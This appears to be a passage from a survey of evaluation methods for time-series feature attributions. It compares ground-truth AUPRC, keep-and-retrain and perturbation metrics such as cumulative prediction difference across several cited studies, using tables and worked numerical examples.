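Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) apply keep-and-retrain to sleep EEG, FordA and animal sounds in *TimeSliver*. They rank time steps by positive score, keep the top $u$ percent and set the rest to zero in both training and test data. They retrain four kinds of network at each $u$ and average the accuracies. The retraining columns show the area under the accuracy curve from 0% to 20% kept, with a maximum of 20. The AUPRC column shows the mean over four separate datasets with planted signals. TimeX++ trains a separate network to produce masks, while TimeSliver, the paper's own model, computes its own scores.

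| Method | AUPRC, planted signals | Retraining, EEG | Retraining, FordA | Retraining, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.96 | 14.52 | 14.99 | 11.35 |
| TimeX++ | 0.79 | 11.84 | 13.83 | 11.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 13.63 | 14.41 | 8.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 14.24 | 14.76 | 8.34 |
| Random | 0.22 | 9.33 | 8.89 | 9.06 |

TimeSliver ranks first in every test, but the order of the other methods changes. Integrated gradients scores far below TimeX++ on planted signals, beats it on EEG and FordA, and does worse than random on audio. The ground-truth and perturbation tests used different datasets, so the changes in order could come from either the tests or the data.

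Keep-and-retrain can also give a high score to a useless explanation. For example, a method might always keep the first steps of a window when the original network predicts class A and the last steps when it predicts class B. The new network can then predict the original network's output from the position of the zeroed steps, even if the kept values are pure noise.

This might partly explain an odd result on EEG, where accuracy dropped sharply once Pandey and colleagues kept every step. They attribute the drop to steps that count against the correct class. But when nothing is masked, the new network also loses any information the mask carried about the original prediction.

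### Class-dependent evaluation effects

To compare the tests directly, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran both on the same synthetic data. Each series has 150 steps of Gaussian noise with variance 1 and one planted feature at a random position. The feature is a level shift, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contain the same kind of feature and differ in one respect:

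- Amplitude: the feature has size 1 in class 0 and size 2 in class 1, and lasts 60 steps in both.
- Length: the feature lasts 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1, and has size 2 in both.

Pairing each of four features with each of two contrasts gives eight datasets, each with 1,000 training, 300 validation and 300 test series. Baer and colleagues standardized the series and trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. They explained the predictions with the gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion.

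For the ground-truth test, they adjusted the AUPRC for the share of steps that contain the feature:

$$\text{adjusted AUPRC} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{share}}{1 - \text{share}}.$$

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. An unadjusted area of 0.6 becomes 0.50 if the feature covers 20% of the series and 0.33 if it covers 40%.

The perturbation test replaced time steps one at a time, with either zero or noise like the background, until it had replaced as many steps as the feature contains. The degradation score was then computed.

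The table gives the adjusted ground-truth scores, averaged over both networks and all three attribution methods.

| Feature | Amplitude: class 0 | Amplitude: class 1 | Length: class 0 | Length: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The ground-truth scores are higher for class 1, which has the stronger or longer feature, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation scores are higher for class 0 in six of the eight.

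Within each class, the two measures were also only weakly related. Baer and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 when they compared the measures for each dataset and class. For sine waves of different amplitude, the correlation was −0.18 in class 0 and 0.11 in class 1. A good result on the perturbation test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation found the planted feature.

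#### Possible explanations

Baer and colleagues conclude that the ground-truth test measures whether high scores fall on the planted feature, while the perturbation test measures whether the model responds when highly scored steps change. They add that a model may rely on only part of a feature. For level shifts, the scores seemed to be concentrated at the edges, which would explain the low results on both tests, because scores at the edges cover little of the feature and replacing a single step has little effect.

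This doesn't explain why the two tests favour opposite classes. Removing a strong feature should make a class 1 window look more like class 0, so one would expect the perturbation test to favour class 1. The networks may instead have tended to assign altered windows to class 1. Class 1 windows would then keep their label regardless of which steps were altered first, and their degradation score would be near zero. Class 0 windows would lose their label, and would do so sooner when the important steps were altered first. This explanation fits Baer and colleagues' earlier suspicion about replacement values. Recording which class the networks assign to heavily altered windows would test it.

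The higher ground-truth scores for class 1 may not reflect better explanations either. A step at the peak of a pulse of height 1 is larger than a random background step 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a pulse of height 2, so a method that returned the input values as scores would also do better on class 1.

### When positive and negative contributions cancel

Many perturbation tests remove a whole group of inputs at once. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, show that this can penalize a correct ranking, because an input that raises the output and one that lowers it can cancel. Take a model with three inputs, all equal to 1:

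$$F = 0.5 + 0.3\,x_1 - 0.3\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3 = 0.6 .$$

The table shows the effect of replacing the two top-ranked inputs with zero.

| Ranking | Output after each replacement | Net change | Sum of the separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size: $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.3, then 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| By signed score: $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$ | 0.3, then 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Ranking inputs by size correctly puts the two strongest first, but perturbing both produces no net change in the output because their effects cancel. The signed ranking does better on this test only because its first two inputs push the output in the same direction.

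Jang and colleagues propose cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which adds up the change at every step:

$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x_k^{\uparrow}) - F(x_{k+1}^{\uparrow})\big\|_1 .$$

Here $x_k^{\uparrow}$ is the window after removing the $k$ inputs with the largest absolute scores, and the norm sums the changes in all class probabilities. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the inputs with the smallest absolute scores first, so lower values are better. In the example, its first step would change the output by 0.1 under the ranking by absolute score and by 0.3 under the signed ranking.

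#### Integrated gradients against mask-based methods

Jang and colleagues trained a GRU to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-III database. They compared integrated gradients with TimeX++, Extrmask and ContraLSP. The last two learn a mask for each window. Extrmask also learns the replacement values, and ContraLSP uses contrastive learning. Their own method, TIMING, modifies integrated gradients by keeping random stretches of the series at their observed values along the integration path, so its scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

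| Method | Predictions unchanged after masking the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD, top 50 inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed ranking | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, ranking by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The two rows for integrated gradients rank the same scores differently. Ranking by signed score gives the best result in the table when the test removes inputs together, but ranking by size gives a higher CPD. Extrmask beats integrated gradients ranked by size when inputs are removed together, but has a much lower CPD. On all six real datasets in the study, integrated gradients had a higher CPD than Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++, whether removed inputs were replaced with zeros or averages. Jang and colleagues explain that mask-based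 methods tend to give no importance to inputs that count against the prediction.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that CPD also has a weakness, because alternating between removing positive and negative inputs can inflate it. For example, a sigmoid classifier whose four inputs contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2 before the sigmoid predicts a probability of 0.5. All four inputs have the same absolute importance, but removing the two positive inputs one after the other changes the probability by a total of 0.48. Removing one positive input and then one negative input changes it by a total of 0.76, because the second removal returns the model to the steep part of the sigmoid.

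#### CPD on data with a known answer

The same study also includes synthetic data, which allows a comparison of CPD with ground truth. In the Switch-Feature dataset, a hidden state determines which of three variables sets the label, and the ground truth marks that variable at each time step.

| Method | CPD | Precision (AUP) | Recall (AUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
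| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| FIT | 0.106 | 0.522 | 0.437 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Across all eleven methods compared, CPD has a rank correlation of about 0.3 with precision and −0.55 with recall. FIT and Dynamask rank worst on both CPD and precision, but the top-ranked methods differ between the two metrics.

The ground-truth labels may contribute to the disagreement. The hidden state is not an input, so the network has to infer it from all three variables, whose averages depend on the state. Changing a variable that the labels do not mark as important can therefore change the prediction. Ranking that variable highly then improves a method's CPD score but counts as an error against the labels.

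Integrated gradients also scores higher than some mask-based methods on ground truth. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.75 for it on the planted FreqShapes data, compared with 0.51 for WinIT and 0.22 for Dynamask. On the SeqComb-UV data, the paper reports 0.58 for integrated gradients, but Pandey and colleagues measured 0.36 on data of the same name. Ground-truth scores can therefore also vary considerably between studies, perhaps because the networks or settings differ.

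### When the two tests should agree

Both tests must favour the same ranking when the model is additive, $F = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Replacing an input then changes the output by the same amount regardless of which other inputs have been replaced, so Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the same scores. Ranking the inputs by absolute score then gives the highest possible cumulative change for every $K$, as long as researchers measure the additive output rather than a probability computed from it.

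The inputs should be independent, so that replacing one does not create a window that cannot occur in the data. The baseline has to be a plausible value that does not point to a particular class. If the ground truth is a planted mask, the model must also use every marked input and no others.

#### Redundancy

A ground-truth mask can mark both copies of a signal even though replacing one of them changes nothing, as in the hand-set test where either of two inputs is enough. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that, with retraining, accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. Under keep-and-retrain, by contrast, a method that credits only one copy gets a full score because that copy is enough for the new network, but its recall against the mask is one half.

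#### Autocorrelation

Replacing a single value in a smooth series creates a jump. For example, a model that adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring values returns 0 for a series that stays at 2. Replacing ten neighbouring interior values with zero creates two jumps and raises the output to 4, while replacing ten separate interior values creates twenty jumps and raises it to 40. A perturbation test would favour a method with scattered scores over one that highlights a single stretch, even though every interior value plays the same role in the model.

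#### Gates

A perturbation test can miss a gate. The earlier forecaster returns the value at lag 1 only if lag 5 is above 1. For its forecast of 3, LRP with no relevance for gates assigned all the relevance to lag 1. Replacing lag 1 with zero reduces the forecast to zero, so a test that only removes the highest-scored inputs first does not reveal that lag 5 was wrongly given no relevance.

Replacing the lowest-scored lags first can reveal the error, but only by chance, because lag 5 ties with the three irrelevant lags. If lag 5 is replaced first, the forecast drops to zero at once and the average gap between the curves is 0. If it is replaced after the irrelevant lags, the gap is 1.8, the highest possible value with zeros as replacements.

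When 1.5 replaces the value at lag 5, the gate stays open and LRP always scores 2.4. Zero-baseline Shapley values split the credit equally between lags 1 and 5, and can score as low as 1.2 on the same test.
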